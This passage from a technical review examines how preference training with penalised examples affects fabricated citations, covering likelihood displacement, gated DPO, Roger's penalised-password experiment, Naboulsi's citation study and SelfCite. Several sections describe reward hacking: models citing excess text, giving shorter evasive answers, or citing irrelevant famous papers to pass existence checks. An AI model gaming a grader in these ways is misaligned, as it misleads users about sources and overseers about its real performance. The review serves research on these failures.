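| Fabricated reference A | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so B's weight grows by a factor of 2.2 and the real reference's by only 1.13. The total of all the weights roughly doubles. After dividing by that total, B's probability is higher than before, and the real reference's is little more than half what it was. The penalised fabrication lost less than 0.01 in probability, while the real reference lost about 0.05. The total probability of fabricated answers rose from 0.81 to 0.89, although training penalised only a fabrication.

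The effect depends on how uneven the distribution is. If the other three answers each had a probability of 0.33, their scores would rise equally. The effect is strongest when the penalised answer is very unlikely, as rejected answers from another model typically are. DPO's weighting does not protect against this at the start of training, when it is the same for every pair.

Squeezing on one prompt can spread to others. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the spread depends on how severe the squeezing is, how similarly the network treats the two cases, and how confident the model already is in the affected answer. Requests for references have similar formats, so there is reason to expect some spread between subjects.

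Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on a standard set of human preferences. DPO lowered the log-probability of accepted answers by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while raising that of the model's own top choice by 5.85. Spread evenly over an answer of 100 tokens, a drop of 11.90 would cut each token's probability by about 11% and make the whole answer about 150,000 times less likely.

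Other models behaved differently. On the same data, accepted answers lost 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, which has about as many parameters. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's accepted answers gained 1.13. A developer can't infer the risk from a model's size and has to measure it.

### Two readings of the same formula

Reward-based training with penalties uses the same softmax, which shares a penalised answer's lost probability among the alternatives in proportion to what they already had. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Zhu and colleagues saw it as a strength, and their penalty-only models kept a wide range of solutions. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises it as a "rich-get-richer" process that favours the dominant line of reasoning over less likely but valid ones.

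Both can be right, since the result depends on which token training penalises. If the top-ranked token is wrong and training penalises it, its probability spreads to the alternatives. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that whenever the penalised token is not the top-ranked one, the top-ranked token gets the largest increase in score. *SPS* (2026) adds that penalising a token with negligible probability hardly changes that token and mainly strengthens whichever tokens are already most probable.

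For references, the checker's misses therefore matter more than the earlier error table suggests. If the checker regularly passes the fabricated reference that the model is most likely to produce, every penalty on a rarer fabrication makes that reference even more likely.

### Removing similar pairs

Razin and colleagues filtered the refusal data using a version of CHES that corrects for length, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

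This filter would leave a developer who has 10,000 pairs with only 500 to 1,500. It would also tend to remove pairs that isolate a sourcing fault, because their answers are otherwise alike, and keep pairs that also differ in length, tone and content. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that a pair unsuited to DPO's loss may still hold useful information. Its method instead searches for small changes to the model that make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

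Collecting more varied answers may be better than discarding similar ones. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from many different models, the accepted answers became more likely and refusal rates did not fall. For citations, this might mean pairing a fabricated answer with an abstention or with a properly sourced answer from elsewhere. Such pairs would teach the model less about choosing between two similar sources.

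### Adding an imitation term

A developer can also add ordinary imitation of the accepted answer to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y⁺ | x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term. In the opening example, outcomes 1 and 2 no longer have the same loss, because the term adds λ · log 4 more to outcome 2. Several groups proposed the term before Razin and colleagues tested it on refusals. It prevented refusal rates from falling, but filtering raised the rates more.

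The term supports one answer but does not control where the rest of the probability goes. It also brings back the risks of imitation. Ren and Sutherland offer an explanation of why imitation can make a model more likely to answer question A falsely, with a fact or phrase from its training answer to question B. With references, the model would cite a real paper for the wrong claim, and a checker that tests only whether the paper exists would accept it.

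### Using the model's own recent answers

On-policy negatives, which are wrong answers sampled from the current model, should reduce squeezing because the model rarely samples answers it considers very unlikely. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose training penalises every wrong answer sampled, and let W be the total probability of wrong answers, p_i the probability of answer i, and η the learning rate. On average, the score of a right answer i then rises by η · p_i · W, and that of a wrong answer i falls by η · p_i · (1 − W).

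In the squeezing example, W is 0.81. On average, B's score now falls by 0.15, while the real reference's score rises by 0.10 and abstention's by 0.06. B's score falls because B is wrong and the model samples it often. This result depends on the checker catching B and on the model sometimes producing an acceptable answer. If W is 1, the average change is zero.

Sampling from the model does not make paired answers less similar, however, and may make them more similar. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves, and Llama's refusal rate still fell by more than half. Answers that were typical of the model when collected also become improbable once training has penalised them, so further passes over the same data penalise answers it now rarely gives. To keep the benefit of sampling, the developer has to sample and check new answers as training proceeds.

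Although GRPO samples new answers, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports a related problem with it, which it calls lazy likelihood displacement. The paper traces this to wrongly penalising particular tokens in incorrect answers. A method that accounts for those tokens improved average mathematics scores on several Qwen2.5 models.

### Easing off once an answer is rare

Since the damage comes from penalising answers that are already improbable, a developer can weaken the penalty at that point. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate,

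g = σ(α · (s − τ))

where s is the typical probability of a token in the rejected answer (a geometric mean), τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the gate closes. With their settings, τ = 0.10 and α = 50, g is almost 1 when s is 0.30, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and under 0.01 when s is close to zero. A second version looks at the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of their average.

By shrinking the rejected term, the gate also makes the two answers look less well separated, so DPO's own weighting stays high for longer and keeps raising the accepted answer's probability.

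This table gives some of their results for Pythia-410M, as changes in log-probability. The gap is the accepted answer's change minus the rejected answer's.

| Method | Gap | Accepted answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Imitation of both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO, which aims at a fixed gap | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which aims at fixed rewards | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
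| DPO with the gate on average probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| DPO with the gate on the tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The method with the widest gap did the most damage to unrelated answers and nearly the most to accepted ones. Both gates reversed the loss for accepted answers, and the gated versions produced positive changes in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, so limiting how far training can push the model may matter more than how the limit is imposed.

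Ren and Sutherland proposed the remedy in the second row, which first runs imitation training on both answers so that the rejected one is no longer improbable when DPO begins. They found that this weakened squeezing, but in Mouiche and Bahi's comparison the probability of accepted answers fell as far as with plain DPO. The remedy would also suit citations badly, because its first stage trains the model to write the fabricated references.

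There is less evidence that gating improves the answers themselves. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated and ungated models' answers to 30 prompts, and the gated model won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in each of the 32 comparisons. But all the comparisons used the same prompts, so they are not independent. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work, and note that the best threshold varies with the model and the data.

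Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, weakened the penalty in a similar way for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that handles images and text. They also drew most rejected answers from the model itself and added a gentler first stage of training. The model scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, compared with 71.1% after plain DPO and 71.8% after imitation alone. Zhang and colleagues credit the weakened penalty with most of the improvement. They tested captions and questions about images, so their results are weak evidence about references.

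Averaging over a whole sourced answer can hide the low probability of an invented title. Suppose 300 tokens of ordinary prose have a typical probability of 0.6 and 20 tokens of an invented title have 0.01. The average for the answer is about 0.46, so the gate stays fully open and training continues to penalise a title that is already rare. A developer who penalises only the reference could calculate the gate from the reference alone.

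### Whether the model keeps what it was penalised for

A model trained to make a particular string improbable may still hold information about that string in its weights, because it has to respond differently to that string than to similar ones. Someone who can see the model's probabilities could look for strings that are suspiciously unlikely. More troublingly, the model itself could use the information in another context.

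Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with passwords. Each was a random sequence of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so the model could not have known any of them beforehand. The model was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards. Training had three phases:

1. Imitation training on 8,192 random passwords after the word "regular", which taught the model the format.
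2. DPO after the same word, with new random passwords as the accepted answers and 2,560 fixed passwords as the rejected ones. The model met each rejected password 60 times.
3. Imitation training on 95% of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalise all of them after "regular".

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, were used as the test. They had appeared in training only as rejected answers, never after "reverse". If the model gave them a raised probability after "reverse", the information could only have come from the penalties.

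A model that had learned nothing about a password would give each token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. At the highest point in phase 3, the average for the test passwords was slightly higher, at about 4.3%, a relative increase of 13%. The result held on average over eight runs and was very unlikely to be due to chance. Picking the highest point favours a positive result, but random passwords that training never repeated stayed slightly below 3.8% when Roger measured them in the same way.

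The increase applies to each token, so over 16 tokens it makes a complete password about seven times as likely. The starting probability was one in 4 × 10²², however, so the model was still extremely unlikely to write out a penalised password. Roger's result shows a trace in the weights, but a temporary one, since it appeared as a bump during phase 3.

The effect also needed favourable conditions. Roger had to use different opening words for the two tasks and freeze half of the network during phase 2. (Roger describes this as the second half in the setup, but refers to the first half in one sentence of the results.) The freezing was meant to keep the memorised passwords in a part of the network that both tasks could use. The effect also disappeared when the test passwords made up more than about a quarter of the rejected ones, and some other Pythia models did not show it.

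Phase 3 is the condition least like ordinary training on rejected citations, because it rewarded the model for reproducing most of the penalised strings. A developer could accidentally do something similar by training one model both to avoid fabricated references in its answers and to write out known fabrications on request, perhaps to test a citation checker. Roger's result suggests that other penalised references might then become slightly more likely when the model is asked for fabrications.

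Mouiche and Bahi also used less repetition, training their models for five or six passes over the data, whereas Roger trained a model on each rejected password 60 times. On-policy training would penalise most invented references once or not at all. It would take a reference that the model invents repeatedly, or one that appears in many rejected answers in a fixed dataset, to come close to 60 penalties.

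A fabricated reference also differs from a random password in that the model usually wrote it before anyone penalised it. If the reference comes back under a new prompt, the simplest explanation is that the penalty had no effect under that prompt. Roger makes the same point about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what training discouraged), which mostly recover abilities the model already had. To test whether penalties themselves leave information that the model can use, a researcher could take references that the model would practically never write, penalise half of them many times, and compare how likely the model is to write each half under other prompts.

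No one appears to have published a replication of Roger's experiment, on larger models or on natural text. The accepted and rejected passwords were all random, so no shared property distinguished the rejected ones, and DPO could lower their probability only by memorising them. Penalising references could likewise make them less probable without teaching the model anything about which papers exist.

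## What training has done to fabricated citations

By the time a developer penalises bad citations, earlier post-training has already taught the model to cite. Naboulsi measured how that earlier training affects fabrication, using three series of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. Two series started from Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and the third from OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each series had four copies: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the model after imitation training, after DPO, and at its final release.

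He gave each copy 900 questions, divided equally among American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third for works that do not exist. He used four versions of the prompt and collected 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its references was fabricated, and as clean if it had no references.

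### A rise that starts with imitation

On the obscure works, Naboulsi estimates that base models fabricated in 4.8% of answers and final models in 56.7%. Most of the increase came during the first step, imitation training, which uses no rejected answers, so penalties can't explain most of it. Compared with the base model, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times as high after imitation training and 17 times as high after DPO, and the last stage didn't raise them further.

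The base models' low rate is misleading, though, because they hardly cite. This table gives the percentage of all answers with at least one reference:

| Series | Base | After imitation | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.3 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 18.7 | 66.6 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 5.3 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The base models here cite references in 15% of their answers on average, and a model that cites at that rate can't fabricate references in more than 15% of its answers, however unreliable they are. Citation frequency also affects the DPO comparison, because the share of answers with references rose by about 19 percentage points at that stage. That rise could account for the extra fabrication even if DPO made no individual reference less reliable.

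Naboulsi wanted to know whether fabrication is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Before collecting any answers, he registered a prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where a correct reference exists but the model probably doesn't remember it. The prediction failed, as the odds of fabrication grew at each stage by a factor only 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for well-known ones, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21.

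That test was weaker than planned because he ran only 12 of the 23 models he had registered, which gave him a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more (a second post-trained version of the larger Llama and two versions of Qwen2.5-72B) raised the chance to 83%. The ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, so fabrication may even have risen less steeply on obscure works.

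These results don't show that preference training causes fabrication, because Naboulsi compared finished models and never varied a reward. A causal test would train the same model twice on the same questions and, in only one run, check the references before rewarding answers. The study is a single-author preprint. Naboulsi works for Sparq, a partner of Anthropic, but paid for the study himself and states that the company had no role in it. The models date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

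### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One version asked the bare question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations. The percentages are Naboulsi's estimates of how many answers contained a fabrication:

| Models | Bare question | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2 | 73.7 |
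| 4 base models, after the addition | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| 11 post-trained models, after the addition | 35.2 | 74.9 |

When Naboulsi added models, the rise in post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall in base models nearly vanished because of Qwen2.5-72B. Although it was released as a base model, its observed rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The original three base models mostly stopped citing when he asked them to cite, so their fall reflects a failure to follow the instruction rather than more careful citing.

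Asking for citations might also produce longer answers, which have more room for references of every kind. A third version of the prompt tested this by asking for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations.

The size of that gap depends on a correction to the labels. Naboulsi found fabrications among the references that the databases had confirmed, and then had the judge review 6,852 of those references. Without the correction, the gap is 12.6 points in the same direction, and the rate when the prompt asks for citations is 57% instead of 74%.

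Some of the rise occurs because answers contain more references. If half of a model's references are fabricated, independently of one another, an answer with one reference contains a fabrication 50% of the time, and an answer with two contains at least one 75% of the time. Across the twelve models, the request raised the average number of references per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-model analysis for the number of references, the odds ratio that measures how differently base and post-trained models respond to the request fell from 6.75 to 2.28. He warns that the adjustment can't separate the two effects cleanly, because the request causes the extra references.

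Training models to follow instructions could explain these results, even if fabrication was never rewarded. A model that has learned to do what the user asks, and can't look anything up, will supply two references, real or not. The fourth version of the prompt allowed models to admit uncertainty, and the share of answers with references fell to 32%, compared with 68% for the bare question. The size of this improvement varied widely between models.

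A developer who tests the effect of penalties with only bare questions would miss much of the fabrication that appears when users ask for sources. Prompts that invite the model to express uncertainty might produce few references of any kind.

### What a careless grader would prefer

If rewards did contribute to fabrication, one plausible route is a grader that gives credit for references without checking them. Naboulsi built a crude grader of this kind, which used only four features of an answer: the number of references, how closely they followed a standard format, how often they contained plausible author names, and how often they contained plausible venues. He trained it on 14,400 answers from the two Llama series, then tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, one from the base model and one from the final release. It favoured the final model's answer in 86% of pairs.

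Among pairs whose numbers of references differed by at most one, that figure fell to 79%. Most of the remaining preference could still come from comparing one reference with none, so he also looked at pairs with equal numbers. For those pairs the figure was 51.6%, barely above chance.

Naboulsi concludes that the grader rewards the number of references and that their appearance adds almost nothing. The evidence that quantity matters is good, but there is little evidence about appearance, because 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of references were ties, each counted as half a win. Those ties probably occurred because neither answer cited anything. The final model's answer won 38 of the other 48 pairs.

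Half of the answers used to train the grader came from base models and half from post-trained ones, so it seems to have learned to tell the two groups apart, with no human preferences involved. Its success shows that a reward for citing more would favour the post-trained models, but the experiment can't show whether any developer's reward model works this way.

### Rejecting citations to the wrong sentences

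Training against bad citations has worked in a setting where the model can't invent a source. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model that answers questions about a long document and follows each statement with the numbers of the sentences meant to support it. The training was therefore meant to reduce citations to sentences that don't support the statement.

They needed no human labels. Let r be a statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. If the citation is necessary, removing E should make r less likely. If it is sufficient, keeping only E should leave r about as likely as before. The two measures are

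necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

and their sum is

score = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives the statement a probability of 0.02 given only the cited sentences and 0.001 given everything else. The score is log 20, or about 3. If the cited sentences are irrelevant and the probabilities are reversed, the score is about −3. The score measures which sentences the model relied on, and these are usually but not always the ones that support the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misread could score well.

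Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 already trained to cite in this format. For each of 2,000 document-question pairs, the model wrote an answer, then sampled up to ten alternatives for each citation and kept the one with the highest score. The original answer became the rejected one, and the same text with the improved citations became the accepted one. They then trained the model on these preference pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy.

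The main measure was citation F1, graded by GPT-4o, which combines recall (how fully the cited sentences support each statement) and precision (whether each citation supports its statement). Averaged over five sets of tasks, it rose from 73.8 to 77.9 with training. Answer correctness stayed about the same, at 69.6 before training and 69.8 after. Sampling citations from the untrained model and keeping the best-scoring ones gave an F1 of 77.5, so the main benefit of training was to avoid that extra sampling each time someone uses the model.

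Further tests on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, compared different uses of the same material. Citation length is measured in tokens across all five sets of tasks.

| Training | Citation F1 | Precision | Citation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| Imitation of the accepted answers | 68.4 | 77.3 | 98.7 |
| Preference pairs, lengths balanced | 71.5 | 82.3 | 105.7 |
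| Preference pairs, lengths not balanced | 60.5 | 62.9 | 152.9 |

Using the rejected answers as well as the accepted ones added about 3 points to what imitation achieved, but the gain depended on balancing the lengths of the citations. The improved citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model could satisfy the training objective by citing more sentences. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations. Without this step, the model cited far too much and performed worse than before training.

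With fabricated references, the same shortcut would probably work in the opposite direction and teach the model to cite less, because checkers reject answers with many references more often. A developer could balance the number of references within each pair for the same reason that Chuang and colleagues balanced lengths.

With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, F1 on HotpotQA fell back to 64.4 and citations grew to 195 tokens. Chuang and colleagues suggest the model had drifted too far from the fixed set of answers. When they instead generated 2,000 new pairs from the updated model and repeated this for three rounds, citation quality kept improving, though the first round helped most.

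The earlier analysis of likelihood displacement suggested that training on nearly identical pairs like these might be risky. The answers stayed as accurate as before, so any displacement did little visible harm. However, the experiment used SimPO and short lists of sentence numbers, and the two full references in a pair would differ in many more tokens.

### How realistic the bad examples need to be

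Chuang and colleagues also made bad citations artificially by randomly shifting the citations in the model's answers to other sentences, then trained the model to prefer the originals. F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 41.6. Starting from the improved citations instead of the originals gave an F1 of 42.3, so the quality of the accepted answers was not the problem. They think random shifts are too unlike the model's real mistakes to be useful.

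Artificial errors did help in Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, which concerns summaries rather than citations. The accepted answers were reference summaries. For the rejected ones, a language model replaced names and other facts with false ones, then paraphrased at least one sentence and added information that the source didn't contain. Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and had GPT-4o judge what percentage of the statements in each summary the source supported:

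| Model size | Before training | Imitation only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72 | 73 | 77 |
| 1.5 billion | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| 3 billion | 91 | 93 | 93 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 96 | 96 |

DPO beat imitation only in the two smaller models. The larger ones already made few errors, so there was less for the negative examples to correct. The completeness of the summaries changed little, rising from 2.57 to 2.66 on a five-point scale in the smallest model and falling from 3.22 to 3.20 in the next smallest.

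The smallest model did best when the rejected summaries had replaced facts and a little unsupported material. Adding a lot of unsupported material gave 71%, slightly worse than no training. Pairing each accepted summary with three rejected ones gave 73% or 74%, depending on the loss. Lakara and colleagues argue that heavy corruption changes the style of the text, and that the model then learns the style instead of learning to stick to the source.

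The two experiments are compatible if bad examples are useful only when they resemble mistakes the model would make. A summary with one wrong name resembles such a mistake, but a citation moved at random mostly doesn't. This suggests that fabricated references written by the model would make better rejected answers than references scrambled by a program.

### Fewer errors and fewer claims

Reward-based training has cut false statements much further, but the answers also became shorter. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a variant of GRPO. Their data included trivia, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable), questions about a supplied document, and open-ended questions whose relevant documents were shown only to the checker. The results below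 come from a version in which the model also summarised its reasoning for the checker.

For short questions, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and an unreadable one −0.2. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than refusing whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right, so the pressure to refuse is mild. On TriviaQA, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, a much harder test, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Nearly all of the drop in wrong answers on SimpleQA came from the model not answering. It also became more selective, and about 12% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 4% before.

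Longer answers scored 1 if the checker found support for every claim, and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting faults and for giving too little information. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 14 claims passes 23% of the time and an answer with 6 claims passes 53% of the time. Even after the full deduction for too little information, the short answer scores 0.33 on average, compared with 0.23 for the long one.

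Both models did make fewer claims after training. Multiplying the published number of claims per answer by the share that passed gives the following averages:

| Test and model | Supported claims, before and after | Unsupported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FactScore, MiMo | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
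| FactScore, Qwen | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact, MiMo | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| LongFact, Qwen | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

FACTS Grounding uses questions about a supplied document, while in the other two tests the model answers from what it already knows. Unsupported claims fell steeply in every row, but supported claims fell too, except for Qwen on FactScore. Qwen also refused about 30% of the FactScore questions. The researchers scored an answer with no claims as correct, so reporting only the share of fully correct answers would have hidden much of the drop in supported claims.

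Wang and colleagues regard short, evasive answers as reward hacking and tried two remedies. When they rewarded answers for having as many claims as the original model's, length recovered late in training, but this variant was the least accurate. When they asked a judge whether the new answer was more informative than the original, the number of claims barely rose. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the long ones contained so many errors.

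The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate test, half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out at test time, the model's accuracy on those questions was zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt permanently.

Training against bad references could likewise lead a model to give fewer references, including good ones. This drop would show up in the average numbers of supportive and faulty references per answer, as in the table above, but not in the percentage of references that are faulty.

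It also matters which references disappear. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people to choose which sentence in each pair of Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences over every other kind, in 57% to 76% of comparisons. The models in the study chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did, in one case by 23%.

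Ando and Harada then ran DPO on about half of the 2,596 usable pairs and tested on the rest. Agreement with people rose by 11.8% in the smallest Llama model, which had started at chance, and by 9.7% in Mistral Large, but fell by 1.6% in Llama 70B. Only one person judged each pair, so it isn't clear how much agreement is possible. This training covers only where a citation belongs, not whether the source exists or supports the sentence. Alongside penalties, it could be used to check that a model hasn't dropped references from medical claims, where readers most want them.

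### What an existence check rewards

Naboulsi told his judge to ignore whether a source supported the claim, so training on its verdicts would reward any real reference, however irrelevant.

The formula behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r / β) and rescales the results, can show what this might do. Suppose a user asks for a source for an obscure claim. A reference that passes the check earns 1, one that fails earns −1, and abstention earns 0. With β = 0.5, passing multiplies an answer's weight by 7.4 and failing multiplies it by 0.14. The starting probabilities are invented:

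| Answer | Before training | After training on existence | After training on existence and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Famous paper that doesn't support the claim | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Real paper that supports the claim | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Abstention | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The existence check nearly eliminates fabrication, but the model now cites an irrelevant famous paper in 77% of its answers. Only one in six of its real references supports the claim, the same proportion as before training, because the check rewards any real paper equally. The model also abstains less often, since citing a famous paper is a safe way to earn the reward. The stricter check produces far better sourcing but leaves more fabrications, 14% compared with 3%, so a developer who counted only fabricated references would choose the worse check.

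Some models may already avoid fabrication by citing famous papers. The two that cited the most famous papers in Naser's audit also had some of the lowest fabrication rates, though the audit didn't cover how they were trained or whether their references supported the claims they were cited for.

A check for support can also be exploited. When Chuang and colleagues always picked the longest citation on HotpotQA, precision fell from 77.9 to 73.6, but recall rose and F1 went up by a point. A model rewarded on F1 could gain a little by citing more of the document, which leaves the reader with more to search through. It might also make its claims vaguer until an available source supports them, which checking the references alone would not catch.

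The choice of judge can also affect training in less predictable ways. Wang and colleagues report that early runs with Gemini Flash as the judge gave worse results than runs with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that also made mistakes but was stricter about what a document supported. They didn't compare judges systematically. A developer needs a second judge or a hand-checked sample for the final scores, because the judge that supplied the rewards would miss the same faults again.

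## Does the model learn to recognise bad sourcing?

A model that fabricates fewer citations after training may have learned to recognise bad ones, but "recognise" can mean several things. The model may give bad citations a lower probability than good ones. It may answer correctly when a user asks whether a reference exists. Or a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), may be able to tell bad citations from good ones. Any of these results could come from memorising the training references, so a test of recognition needs references that were not in the training data.

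A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, DPO made Roger's random passwords less likely without giving the model any way to judge a new one. A chatbot may also invent a paper and correctly say in a fresh conversation that no such paper exists, yet still be likely to write the reference. If nothing in training has connected a network's internal signal of fabrication to what the model writes or how it answers questions, the signal may be readable while the model still writes a fabricated citation and confirms it when asked. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a set of tests on court citations, allows for such differences by scoring citation recovery and error detection as separate tasks.

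### What a fall in fabrication can prove

The argument that penalty training only shifts a model's outputs runs as follows:

1. The training loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the training set.
2. Many changes to the model reduce that loss, such as citing less, avoiding a certain style of title or falling back on a few famous papers.
3. Any of these changes can also reduce the number of fabricated citations.
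4. A lower number therefore doesn't show that the model can tell real works from invented ones.

The conclusion follows, but it is only about evidence. The form of the loss doesn't prevent a model from learning to recognise bad sourcing. A spam filter's loss also depends only on probabilities, and spam filters learn to sort messages that were not in their training data. An experiment supports the claim that other changes can satisfy the loss. When Chuang and colleagues left the lengths of their preference pairs unbalanced, the model learned to cite more text and its citations got worse.

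Someone who thinks the model has learned to recognise bad sourcing can reply with a harder test, which pairs fabricated references that were not in the training data with real references of the same style and subject. If training lowers the probability of the fabricated references and leaves that of the real ones unchanged, the model must be computing something that differs between the two groups. Otherwise, both probabilities would have changed in the same way.

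This reply is sound, but the feature that separates the groups could be familiarity, meaning how much trace a work has left in the weights, rather than existence. Familiarity is a useful guide because well-known papers leave traces and most invented ones don't, but it fails for real papers that are too new or too obscure. When *HALLMARK* asked language models to judge references without search, most of them flagged too many real papers published after their training data ended. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced the problem, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict.

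Training on the form of references cannot teach a model to tell a new paper's title from an invented one if the two look alike. For example, the title of a paper published last week and an invented title on the same subject may both be well formed, with neither appearing in any text the model has seen. The model can then only guess which is real.

The cost is easy to calculate using the AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random fabricated reference as more suspect than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose that 70% of the real references in a test have left a trace in the model, 30% have not, and none of the fabricated ones has. With form and subject matched, the best possible AUC is

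0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

More negative examples would not raise this ceiling, though they might help a model get closer to it. A database lookup could raise it.

### Measuring selectivity

A selective fall is one in which fabricated citations disappear faster than real ones. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers with one reference each, of which 60 are real and 40 fabricated. Two training methods then produce models X and Y:

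| | Before | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers citing a real work | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| Answers citing a fabricated work | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Fabricated share of citations | 40% | 40% | 8% |

Model X fabricates citations half as often as before, but it also cites real works half as often, so the same share of its citations is fabricated. Model Y has kept 92% of its real citations and only 13% of its fabricated ones.

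An odds ratio expresses this in one number. If R is the number of real citations and F the number of fabricated ones, then

selectivity = (F_after / R_after) / (F_before / R_before)

The result is 1 for model X and 0.14 for model Y. Lower values mean a more selective fall.

The same calculation works for wrong and right answers. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards, its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and its right ones from 2.7% to 1.8%. Wrong answers fell to 18% of their original rate and right answers to 67%, a ratio of 0.28, so the fall was fairly selective even though the model mostly stopped answering. The training also rewarded right answers and refusals, so the result can't be attributed to negative examples alone.

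A low ratio can still mislead. Suppose 35 of the 40 fabricated references came from questions about law, along with 5 of the 60 real ones. A model that abstained on every legal question would have 55 real citations, 5 fabricated ones and 40 abstentions, exactly like model Y. Evaluators therefore have to make the comparison within each subject. They also have to check that each source supports the claim it is cited for, because a model could maintain its total of real citations by citing the same famous textbook in every answer.

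A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out recognition either, because Model X might judge sourcing perfectly when asked and still abstain on half of all questions at random.

### Choosing between given answers

The judge that Hamdan and Yuret built offers some of the best evidence that wrong answers can improve discrimination on new questions. It scores a candidate answer a to a question q by a log-likelihood ratio,

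score = log p⁺(a | q) − log p⁻(a | q)

where p⁺ comes from a copy of the model trained on right answers and p⁻ from a copy trained on wrong ones. One of their school science questions asks which substance is a compound. Table salt is right, and salt water, a mixture, is a near miss. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 |
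| Salt water | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
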